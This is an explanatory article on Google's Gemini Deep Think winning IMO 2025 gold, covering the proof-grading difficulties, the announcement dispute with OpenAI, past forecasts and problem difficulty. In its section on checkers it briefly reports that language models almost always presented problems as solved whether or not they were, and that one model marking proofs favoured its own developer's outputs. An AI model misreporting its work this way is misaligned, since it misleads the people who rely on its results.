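# Gemini Deep Think and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

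## The Olympiad and how Deep Think works

Gemini Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini language models that pursues several lines of reasoning at once before answering. In July 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, ran a specially trained version (the "IMO version" from here on) on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, or IMO. It scored 35 of 42 points, exactly that year's gold-medal threshold. DeepMind's 2024 entry had missed gold by one point. It was a very different system, which wrote its proofs in a programming language and took days over most of them.

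### The contest and its marking

The IMO is a yearly contest for pre-university students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone. On each of two successive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. Each problem is worth seven points. Shortly before the 2025 contest, the research group Epoch AI wrote that roughly the top 8% of contestants earn gold. Gold required five complete solutions in seven of the previous ten years and four in the other three.

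Contestants earn points for their proofs. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a contestant who finds the right one without proving it gets at most one of the seven points.

That rule makes the IMO awkward for AI developers, because a computer can mark a short answer far more easily than a proof. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic marker for short answers from an ordinary Gemini model and compared it with human experts. It agreed with them on 517 of 525 correct answers and 274 of 275 wrong ones. The team also built a marker for proofs and judged it a reasonable proxy for human marking, but still relied on human experts for its main results.

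Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines, and a single unjustified step can invalidate everything after it. Even experts disagree about how many points to deduct for such a step. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the IMO's format, and had two people grade each of the 48 altered solutions out of seven. The two gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the twenty language models in the study matched that agreement.

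The same difficulty affects training. Developers improve a model's mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. When the answers are short, a program can supply the reward millions of times. Models trained this way became very good at finding answers but remained poor at justifying them. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven leading models that spring's USAMO problems and had former olympiad contestants mark the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 out of 42 points, the best result among models already public when the problems came out. The best of the later models averaged 12.6, and most models scored under 5%. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition in Problem 5 but submitted only the number 2, apparently because it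 had been trained to end with a single boxed answer.

### The 2024 entry: proofs a computer can check

One way to avoid the marking problem is to write formal proofs. These are written in a language such as Lean, where every inference follows fixed rules and a small program, the kernel, checks the whole proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, it is correct. A natural-language proof, the kind students write, has no such guarantee, so a person or another model must check it.

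Google DeepMind took the formal approach in 2024 with two systems. AlphaProof handled everything except geometry. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof's neural network takes the current state of a Lean proof, proposes next steps and estimates how much work remains, while a search program tries the proposals and follows the promising branches. The team used a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal versions, many of them faulty but still usable as exercises. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them, with Lean checking the proofs. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine that derives geometric facts by rule. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong,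 2025) reports that it could solve 84% of the IMO geometry problems from the preceding 25 years.

Neither system could work from the problems as written. Human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and their first day's attempts at one of the combinatorics problems failed. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general Gemini model proposed 500 candidates and AlphaProof tried to refute them. On Problem 1 it refuted 99% of the wrong candidates, taking ten minutes on each. For each problem, the team then generated hundreds of thousands of variants, simpler or more general than the original, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could prove the original. This process took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved.

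AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. The two combinatorics problems went unsolved. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions under IMO rules and gave each full points, for a total of 28, when gold required 29.

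It is debatable how much credit the result deserves. AlphaProof's three solutions included Problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Epoch AI was not very concerned that the computation took days, since engineering usually reduces such times. It was less impressed by the proof, a long case-by-case argument that applied the given property repeatedly and that no person would want to read. The IMO's guide for markers had seven solutions to the problem, none similar to AlphaProof's. Lean guarantees that a proof is valid but does not check whether it contains an idea.

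That same summer, DeepMind also tested a system that reasoned in ordinary language, but reported only that its results "showed great promise". The 2025 entry took the same approach. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, state that the IMO version produced prose proofs from the official problem texts within the 4.5-hour limit, with no human translation of the problems or proofs. Willison (2025), in a post about this announcement, adds that the model had no tools or internet access, so it could not use Lean. The new approach was faster and more general, but the model had to find the errors in its own prose, without the Lean kernel that had confirmed when AlphaProof's proofs were complete in 2024.

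### Deep Think and parallel thinking

Google announced Deep Think on 20 May 2025 at I/O, its yearly developer conference, as an experimental mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave it first to selected testers. Google's *Gemini 2.5* post called the mode's USAMO result "impressive", but its text gave no score. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) reports a score of 49.4%, about twice what Petrov and colleagues had found for Gemini 2.5 Pro without the new mode. Part of the gain came from Problem 2, a medium-difficulty problem that no publicly available model could solve. Epoch AI read Deep Think's solution and found it reasonably human in style, careful and fairly deep, though not especially creative.

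The IMO version did better still on the same exam, scoring 69.0% when Luong and colleagues later had experts mark its answers. That score calls for some caution because the six USAMO problems belong to a benchmark the team had used while developing the model. But the model also scored 61.1% on 18 problems that olympiad medallists had written for the benchmark, so familiarity with a published exam cannot explain much of its strength. OpenAI's o3 scored 52.4% on the USAMO problems and 15.1% on those 18.

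An ordinary reasoning model writes out one long chain of intermediate steps and then answers. A longer chain uses more test-time compute (computation used for answering rather than training) and tends to be more accurate, but a chain that starts in the wrong direction may never recover. Parallel thinking uses the extra computation to explore several approaches at once. Google's descriptions, taken together, suggest a rough sequence. The model starts several candidate approaches, then develops and criticises them. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes multiple hypotheses that the model will "carefully critique" before it answers. The model may then revise a candidate or merge two of them, as Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (August 2025) describes, before it gives a single answer. Google also trained the model itself to make use of these longer, branching explorations.

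Little else is public. In May, Wiggers (2025) noted in the TechCrunch article *‘Deep Think’ boosts the performance of Google’s flagship Google Gemini AI model* that the company was vague about how Deep Think worked. Google has not disclosed how many attempts the IMO version ran in parallel, whether they could exchange results, or how the system combined them, which could mean a vote, a separate judging model or a final pass that rewrites everything. Nor has it published the prompts or how much computing power the system used. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from seven months after the contest, adds only that parallel thinking means "exploring multiple proof branches simultaneously". The related model it describes ended with a long chain of verification calls, in which the system repeatedly checks its output, but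 the paper does not say whether the IMO version did anything similar.

### Why the checker decides so much

The simplest form of parallel thinking is best-of-n, in which the model generates n attempts and submits only the one that looks best. The blog post *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* reproduces a comment in which the mathematician Terence Tao compared this to an olympiad team whose six students all solve the same problem and hand their work to the team leader, who submits only the best solution. He wrote that students who could not count on bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under relaxed rules like these.

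A hypothetical example shows the advantage of making many attempts at a problem. The numbers are invented, and the example makes no claim about Google's method. Suppose a model proves a given problem correctly in 30% of its attempts. The probability that sixteen independent attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.003, so there is a 99.7% chance that at least one proof is correct. The system can therefore solve the problem almost every time, provided that it has a way to identify a correct proof.

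Now add a checker that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Of all attempts, 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% are correct and pass, while 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% are wrong and pass anyway. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is therefore 27/34, about 79%. A system that submits an accepted proof at random will be wrong roughly one time in five, although the right proof is almost always in the pile. Running a thousand attempts would not help, since the ratio stays where it is. A better checker would, and on harder problems a good one becomes indispensable:

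| Wrong proofs the checker accepts | Accepted proofs that are correct, if 30% of attempts succeed | The same, if 5% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 83% |
| 10% | 79% | 32% |
| 30% | 56% | 14% |

The checker accepts 90% of correct proofs throughout. In the right-hand column, wrong proofs outnumber correct ones by so much that even if the checker accepts only a small share of them, most of the proofs it accepts are wrong. This is the situation on the last problem of each IMO day.

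Both assumptions in the example are optimistic. Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same model. Petrov and colleagues found that a model would often try the same wrong strategy in all four of its runs at a problem. In the extreme case, where a model always solves 30% of problems and never solves the others, sixteen attempts at each problem would solve no more problems than a single attempt. Parallel attempts help only to the extent that they differ, which is presumably one reason Google trained the model to work this way instead of merely sampling from it many times.

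Language models were also poor at checking proofs in early 2025. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a correct solution and a marking scheme for each USAMO problem and asked them to mark the proofs. Two inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, OpenAI's o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured the output of OpenAI's models by 41%. The researchers also found that models almost always presented a problem as solved, whether or not it was. These results are discouraging for any system that must judge its own work.

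Choosing among attempts can still help. According to Google's technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, with a single attempt and 67.2% when the system could choose among several. Merging attempts may work better than choosing one, since one attempt can contain the lemma that another lacks. The arithmetic above doesn't account for this.

### What Google added for the Olympiad

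The IMO version of Deep Think differed from the May version in its training and instructions. Luong and Lockhart write that it was trained with new reinforcement learning techniques that draw on more multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It was also given access to a curated corpus of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. In its thread on the result, which also appears in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, DeepMind mentions more thinking time as well. Google later said this model takes hours over a hard problem.

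Of these, the training bears most directly on the weakness that the USAMO had exposed. In *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* (Whitwam, 2025), project leader Thang Luong said that models rewarded for final answers reach the right result with "incomplete reasoning", and that his team had trained on long, fully written solutions instead. He did not explain what graded the model's own proofs during training. This is probably the most consequential gap in the account, because rewarding proofs requires some way to grade them. The "access" to the corpus is also ambiguous, since it could mean further training material or a collection of solutions that the model could consult while it worked.

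Shortly after the announcement, Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher on the IMO team, said that a Deep Think system without the IMO material or IMO-specific instructions had reached the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. His statement addresses the suspicion, raised by the corpus and the hints, that Google had coached its model for one exam. If he is right, the model did not need either to reach that score, and the result came from the general training, the parallel search and the hours of computation. The Decoder's report does not include that system's proofs or name anyone who marked them, so for now the claim rests on Ramasesh's word.

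## July 2025: the score, the grading and the dispute with OpenAI

In July 2025 the IMO version of Deep Think earned full marks on Problems 1 to 5 of the Olympiad and nothing on Problem 6. OpenAI had reported the same marks for an unreleased model two days before Google did. The dispute that followed was about who had marked the proofs and whether OpenAI should have waited to announce its result, and had little to do with mistakes in the proofs.

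### A score exactly on the line

Five complete solutions earn 35 points, which was the cutoff for gold. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) puts the silver cutoff at 28 and lists the marks of the six British contestants. Three of them had the same scores as the two models, with seven points on each of the first five problems and zero on the last. The olympiad coach Evan Chen, who helped to mark the contest, mentions a 45-way tie at 35 points in his post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported 67 gold medallists among 630 contestants, while the IMO's *Results* table now lists 72. On either count, most gold medallists scored exactly 35.

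With 34 points, either system would have reached only the silver standard. That was unusual. The IMO's table has no gold line above 34 between 2006 and 2024, so the same 34 points would have earned gold in each of those nineteen contests. The colour of the medal is therefore a poor guide to how strong the systems were. But it made the headlines, and it depended on whether a marker could find one point to deduct in five long proofs. (Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu escaped this problem a year later with full marks, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).)

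### How coordinators arrive at a mark

At the IMO, officials called coordinators each work on one problem and agree on its scores with the leaders of the national teams. According to Chen, a problem's coordinators first try it themselves, then write a marking scheme that sets the marks for partial progress, all before seeing any scripts. After reading the scripts, they meet each leader, who makes the best honest case for the student while the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. Chen worked on Problem 3 in 2025 and read about a hundred scripts. The marking scheme was so strict that he several times called over the problem's captain to assure a leader that he was applying it as intended.

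Some scripts fitted the marking scheme badly. In some of these, the student's construction worked except for one wrong value, and in others a small, fixable mistake made the final answer too low.

A complete, clearly written proof should get seven points from any competent marker. The choice of marker matters when a step is missing or obscure, because a friendly marker may fill it in without noticing, while a coordinator may deduct a point. Neutral experts also disagree over such cases, as did the two markers in Ospanov and colleagues' experiment.

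Joseph Myers, one of the two mathematicians who had marked DeepMind's 2024 entry, anticipated the difficulty. On 28 June 2025, in the online thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), he described how to test prose proofs fairly. He wrote that the AI's work should be marked by coordinators who had marked students' work on the same problems that year. If a model made many attempts, the model itself should choose which to submit, and its submission should be no longer than a human contestant might produce. He added that because the IMO keeps its marking schemes private, any developer wanting an independent assessment should already have been talking to the organisers.

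Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, also worried in the same thread that nobody knew which companies would enter, or which would keep quiet after a bad result. He was nervous about "possible chaos" in July.

### From the exams to 28 July

Contestants took the two exams on 15 and 16 July on the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia. The IMO had invited selected AI companies to present their work to students at a fringe event. These companies also privately tested unreleased models on that year's problems. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, emailed coordinators asking them to grade AI entries. According to a March 2026 investigation by El País, coordinators objected in writing, citing concerns about attention, money and scientific transparency.

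Relations with the industry were already sour for another reason. Myers wrote that programs collecting web pages for AI companies had apparently overloaded the system coordinators used to enter scores, and that the organisers had therefore taken down the public live scoreboard.

The closing ceremony took place on Saturday 19 July. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced his company's result on X at 5.50 p.m. Queensland time that day (12.50 a.m. in California), according to the timestamp encoded in the post's identifying number. The post *openai claims imo gold medal* reproduces his text. By his account, the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, from the official problem texts and without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and then all agreed on the scores. The model produced no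 solution to Problem 6. Wei also put the five proofs online.

One of the contest's volunteer graders wrote in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) that an AI company made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner that followed, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader names neither company. The first is almost certainly OpenAI, but nothing in the post identifies the second.

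Google published its result and its proofs on 21 July. Harmonic, a start-up whose model writes formal proofs in Lean, waited until 28 July, California time. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl reports that Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems, and that ByteDance reached silver level with four.

Formal entries avoid most of the dispute over grading, since Lean checks the argument, but they raise a smaller one over how the problem is stated. Buzzard had pointed out in June that a team can choose how to translate a problem into Lean, and may privately try several versions until its system makes progress on one. He had suggested an official translation to the organisers and received no reply.

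### Coordinators and former medallists

OpenAI's three markers presumably knew what an olympiad proof should look like, but they were working for the company's own evaluation and did not have the IMO's private marking scheme unless someone had passed it on. They also had not just read a hundred student scripts on the same problem, which is how a coordinator learns to treat similar gaps alike. Myers did not think that any of the 91 coordinators on the Sunshine Coast had assessed OpenAI's proofs. The markers' unanimity reduces the risk that one of them was careless, but all three could have been too lenient.

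This mattered because of the style of the proofs. OpenAI's were terse and often ungrammatical, and Wei apologised for their "distinct style". Readers in Andy Jiang's thread disagreed about how much the style mattered. Jiang skimmed some of the proofs and found them quite clear mathematically, though he did not check them. Another participant could not understand them and concluded that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Dolinar reported that the graders had found Google's proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

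OpenAI's grading was weaker than Google's, but publishing the proofs makes up for much of that. Anyone with olympiad training could check the five proofs, and many people had a motive to find an error, so a seriously wrong proof would have been hard to hide. It is less certain that a strict coordinator would have given all five proofs seven points. OpenAI's claimed score of 35 was exactly the gold cutoff, so losing a single point would have meant silver. Google's score is better supported on this point.

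### When the companies were free to publish

The people involved gave different accounts of what the IMO had asked for:

| Who | When AI companies could publish, on that account |
|---|---|
| Noam Brown, OpenAI, quoted by Willison | After the award ceremony. An IMO board member asked for this, and nobody asked for anything later |
| Joseph Myers, in Jiang's thread | At least a week after the closing ceremony, in the general view of the coordinators |
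| Harmonic, on X | On 28 July, at the request of the IMO Board |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, quoted by Willison | After independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Harmonic described a request to the companies that took part, and OpenAI was not one of them. Mikhail Samin, who publicly criticised OpenAI over the affair, wrote that the participating companies had agreed the date with IMO officials in person on 16 July. Brown could therefore have honoured the only request he had received and still published nine days before the date the others had accepted. Even so, Myers reported a general feeling among coordinators and the jury that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the contest. He had spoken to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing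 party, and she was happy for him to pass this on.

Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI posted before or after the closing ceremony. According to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, a coordinator told Samin that OpenAI had posted before it, which would make Brown's account false. The better evidence favours Brown. The grader who complained about the announcement placed it after the students had received their medals, and Myers, who was also critical of OpenAI, wrote that it came before the closing *party*. Samin's source and Myers used almost the same words about rudeness, so both reports may well come from one account, with "party" changed to "ceremony" in the retelling.

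It remains unclear whether the IMO offered OpenAI a proper chance to take part. Brown wrote that the organisers had emailed about two months earlier to propose a formal version of the contest, in Lean. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and that nobody approached the company about a natural-language option. In 2026 Dolinar said instead that the IMO had invited OpenAI and OpenAI had not responded. The accounts conflict, though the two men may have had different messages in mind. Brown's own posts are also hard to reconcile. In one that Ars Technica quotes, he wrote that OpenAI was not in touch with the IMO, apart from his talk with one organiser just before the announcement.

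Google's announcement on 21 July also came a week before the date that Harmonic gave. Ars Technica reported that Google had prepared its announcement for the agreed date and brought it forward because of OpenAI's. Hassabis wrote that Google had "now been given permission" to publish, which is consistent with that report. Thang Luong, who led the project, told Axios that Google had waited for the IMO's certification out of respect for the students. According to an early rumour, Google's publicity department had caused the delay, but Willison, who had repeated the rumour, corrected it the same day.

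### What "official" covered

In their announcement, Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results by the criteria they apply to students. Dolinar confirmed the score of 35 in a statement on the same page. A note at the foot of the page describes the IMO's role more narrowly, stating that it confirmed the submitted answers were complete and correct but that its review did not cover Google's system, processes or underlying model.

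Dolinar had made the same distinction on 19 July, in the IMO's statement for the closing day. The organisation could vouch only for the proofs. It could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used, whether people had been involved and whether the results could be reproduced. "Official" therefore applies to the marks on the five proofs. Google's claims about how the model produced them, including the time limit and the absence of human help, rest on the company's own word, as do OpenAI's claims about its model.

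Some people objected even to that limited use of the word. The day after Google's announcement, the grader who wrote *IMO 2025* called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best". The grader argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from sending work through channels that everyone responsible for the problems and the marking has endorsed. Riehl also described both companies' gold medals as unofficial.

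The objection has some force, but Dolinar, the IMO's president, publicly confirmed the score and described what the graders had thought of the proofs. That makes Google's grading more than a private favour from a few coordinators. It is unclear from his statement how closely the marking followed the usual procedure, with its marking scheme, problem captain and comparison with other scripts. The shortcut probably changed little for complete proofs, since the finer rules mostly govern partial credit. The use of laptops at dinner is more troubling as a way to certify results, but the grader did not connect it with Google, so it would be wrong to assume that Google's marks came from that dinner.

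The arrangement had another weakness, which Buzzard had feared. A company could test its model in private and never disclose the result, whereas the IMO publishes students' scores, even zeros. El País reported that one AI-written solution to Problem 5 was worthless. The newspaper did not name the company, so its report is not evidence against Google's or OpenAI's entry, but it does suggest that the announced scores came from a larger set of attempts, some of which went badly.

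### Tao's objection to the comparison

Terence Tao argued that the conditions of a contest affect what a score means, even if coordinators mark every proof according to the rules. He described ways a team leader could change those conditions while the students still wrote the solutions themselves. The leader might submit only the best of the six students' solutions, give the students several days per problem, or put them in an imaginary machine that fits months of thinking into four and a half hours. The leader might also rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow textbooks and computer algebra, let all six students work together, or steer them away from dead ends. If nothing worked, the team could withdraw without anyone hearing of it.

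According to Google, the model had no extra days, rewritten questions or outside tools. But its instructions included hints and it followed several lines of reasoning in parallel, both of which resemble items on Tao's list. The imaginary machine is the hardest item to judge, because Google has not disclosed how many processors the model used, and in four and a half hours they could do far more work than a student can.

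Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, without a controlled test whose rules the competing teams had not chosen. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance, and later added that he was not referring to one particular result.

A correct proof is valid whether a student or a model wrote it, as the IMO's closing statement said. Even with extra time and five teammates, most teenagers would not completely solve five IMO problems. Tao's argument counts most against rankings, such as claims that Google and OpenAI tied or that either model was as good as the students who also scored 35. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, also cautions against comparisons over time, because the exam varies so much from year to year that the rise from 28 points to 35 is not a reliable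 measure of progress.

Human involvement is different because it affects who deserves credit for the proofs as well as how to rank them. If someone at either company had guided the model towards a method or picked out its good attempts, the proofs would be just as sound, but that person would deserve part of the credit.

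## How hard the problems were and what forecasters concluded

Most recorded forecasts had put the chance of an AI winning gold by July 2025 below 50%, some far below. But the exam had five problems of easy to medium difficulty and one that almost no one solved. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concluded that the contest had revealed little about new AI capabilities.

### A bet worth one bit

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 under the contest's time limits, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky's probability was more than twice Christiano's, and that ratio determines how much credit he gets for the forecast.

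If Christiano's forecast was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the likelihood ratio is 2, which is one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI reached gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. One bit is modest evidence, the same amount that someone who correctly calls a coin toss with certainty gains over someone who said 50%. Christiano at first recommended reweighting the two of them this way, then moved the advice to a footnote because neither had thought carefully about the question.

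He also gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which his rules identified as Problem 6 in most years, including 2025. No AI solved it. In 2022, a commenter who had won an IMO silver medal told him that the two probabilities should be much further apart. The commenter pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 all suited machines, so a specialised program might have scored 35 without coming close to solving Problem 6. The 2025 scores matched this pattern, although the systems were language models.

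Christiano had said in advance how an AI gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI quickly far surpasses human ability, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both updates would be somewhat smaller if, as happened, AI reached gold in only some of the four years and without solving the hardest problems. He expected to learn little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been investing in theorem proving.

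He later posted a note on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, explaining how he would judge the bet. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. A system could write many proofs, as long as the system itself chose which one would be scored. The dispute over who had marked OpenAI's proofs therefore hardly affected the bet. A reader of the original post reports that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

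According to the same note, Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew. But he also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low cutoff, but the 2025 cutoff was high and a language model met it.

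### Superforecasters, markets and an OpenAI researcher

Some forecasters did worse than Christiano. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, had put the probability of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%. Domain experts had put it at 8.6%, which scores almost two bits better by the arithmetic of the bet. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks.

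Across all 38 questions that had resolved, many of them about climate technology or weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so an accurate forecast about the Olympiad is weak evidence that someone is right about the dangers of AI.

Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. He recalled in the announcement that in 2021 his doctoral adviser had made him forecast that progress up to July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a benchmark of short-answer competition problems far easier than the IMO's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

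Forecasts made just before the contest were much closer. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which required the human time limits, stood at 44% around 1 July 2025 and 38% about a week later. The market on Christiano's bet stood at 45% shortly before the exams. Traders thought AI was more likely than not to miss gold, even though DeepMind had come within a point of it the year before.

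In March 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a stricter question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which excludes systems that their developers keep private, such as Google's and OpenAI's. In October 2024 the median forecast was July 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2025 to October 2028. The two golds at the 2025 contest left the question open, and the estimate afterward was 15 August 2026, close to the earlier median.

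### Five moderate problems and one brutal one

Evan Chen rates olympiad problems on his personal MOHS scale, which rises from 0 in steps of five. He rated the six 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Burnham based his argument on these ratings in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). An IMO normally has two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other IMO had five problems rated 25 or below, and Chen had given only two other problems a 50.

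AI had already solved problems rated above 25. The USAMO problem that Deep Think solved in May 2025 was rated 30, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than those AI had solved before, while the sixth was harder than any of them. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the exam could not test whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

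Before the contest, Burnham had given only a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or 6 or produce a creative solution, as Epoch AI recorded at the time. Two models then solved Problem 3, so an event he had thought very unlikely happened. He argues that this Problem 3 was unusually straightforward for its place in the exam, and the mathematics supports this.

### Problem 3, step by step

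The problem concerns functions f that map positive integers to positive integers, such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every positive integer n.

Because the condition holds for every pair of numbers, a solver can substitute convenient ones. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It obviously divides the second term, so it must divide n^n as well. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p. The rest follows the outline of Chen's reference solution, which Epoch AI reproduces:

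1. Suppose f(p) is greater than 1 for some prime p. Setting a = p and using Fermat's little theorem shows that p divides b − f(b) for every b. If infinitely many primes behave like this, then f(b) = b for every b, and the function stays well under the bound. Otherwise f(q) = 1 for every large enough prime q, so p divides q − 1 for all of them. No odd p can do that, because some large primes leave a remainder of 2 when divided by p. So f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
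2. Now suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides r^n − 1, so r does too, which is impossible. Hence f(n) is a power of 2.
3. If n is odd, f(n) divides the odd number n^n and must be 1. If n is even, setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1. The largest power of 2 in that number is four times the largest power of 2 dividing n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.
4. Some function reaches this limit. Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4 and 2 for all other even n. This satisfies the condition, and f(4) = 4 × 4. The answer is c = 4.

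The proof needs care and some standard number theory, but a solver who keeps substituting small numbers and primes will find most of it. Google's and OpenAI's models used the same approach with minor variations.

### Problem 6 and the tempting answer

Problem 6 is easier to understand but far harder to solve. The solver must find the fewest non-overlapping rectangular tiles that leave exactly one empty square in each row and each column of a 2025 by 2025 grid.

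An obvious method leaves a diagonal empty and fills the rest of each row with strips. The first and last rows need one strip each and the other 2,023 rows need two, for a total of 4,048 tiles. On a 4 by 4 grid, this method takes six tiles. A better arrangement puts a 2 by 2 tile in the centre and four 1 by 2 tiles around it, like the blades of a pinwheel. It also leaves one empty square in every row and column, but uses only five tiles. Since 2025 is 45², extending this pattern to the full grid takes 44² = 1,936 large squares and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller rectangles around the edge, or 2,112 tiles in total.

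That is the true minimum, but a contestant still had to prove that no other arrangement gives a smaller number. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Ernest Davis and Marcus, 2025) reports that six of the 630 contestants earned full marks. Another 45 got a single point. Burnham inferred from the marks that no language model had found even the number 2,112. However, an OpenAI researcher said the company's model had recognised that it lacked the right answer, which would be a useful ability.

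### What public models could do

If the five solved problems were within the known reach of AI, models already on sale should have come close to solving them. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues tested this soon after the exam (*MathArena*, 2025). Each model wrote 32 proofs of a problem and then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Two human judges marked the winning proof without knowing which model had written it. The team ran this procedure four times per problem.

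Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models released before the contest, with an average of 13.3 points out of 42. OpenAI's o3 followed with 7.0. A bronze medal required 19. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest and might therefore have trained on the problems, later scored 16.0. Selecting among the models' proofs had raised their scores considerably. One judge looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored under 10% without selection.

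| Problem | Field | MOHS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | IMO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics, geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Chen's ratings predict these scores badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on Problem 3, the hardest of the five for people, and nearly failed Problem 1, the easiest. Problem 1 asks how many of n lines covering a triangular array of points can avoid being parallel to a side of the triangle. A person sees that for n of four or more, one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3. Chen explains this reduction in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs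 of algebra. Burnham suspects that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes the step easy for people.

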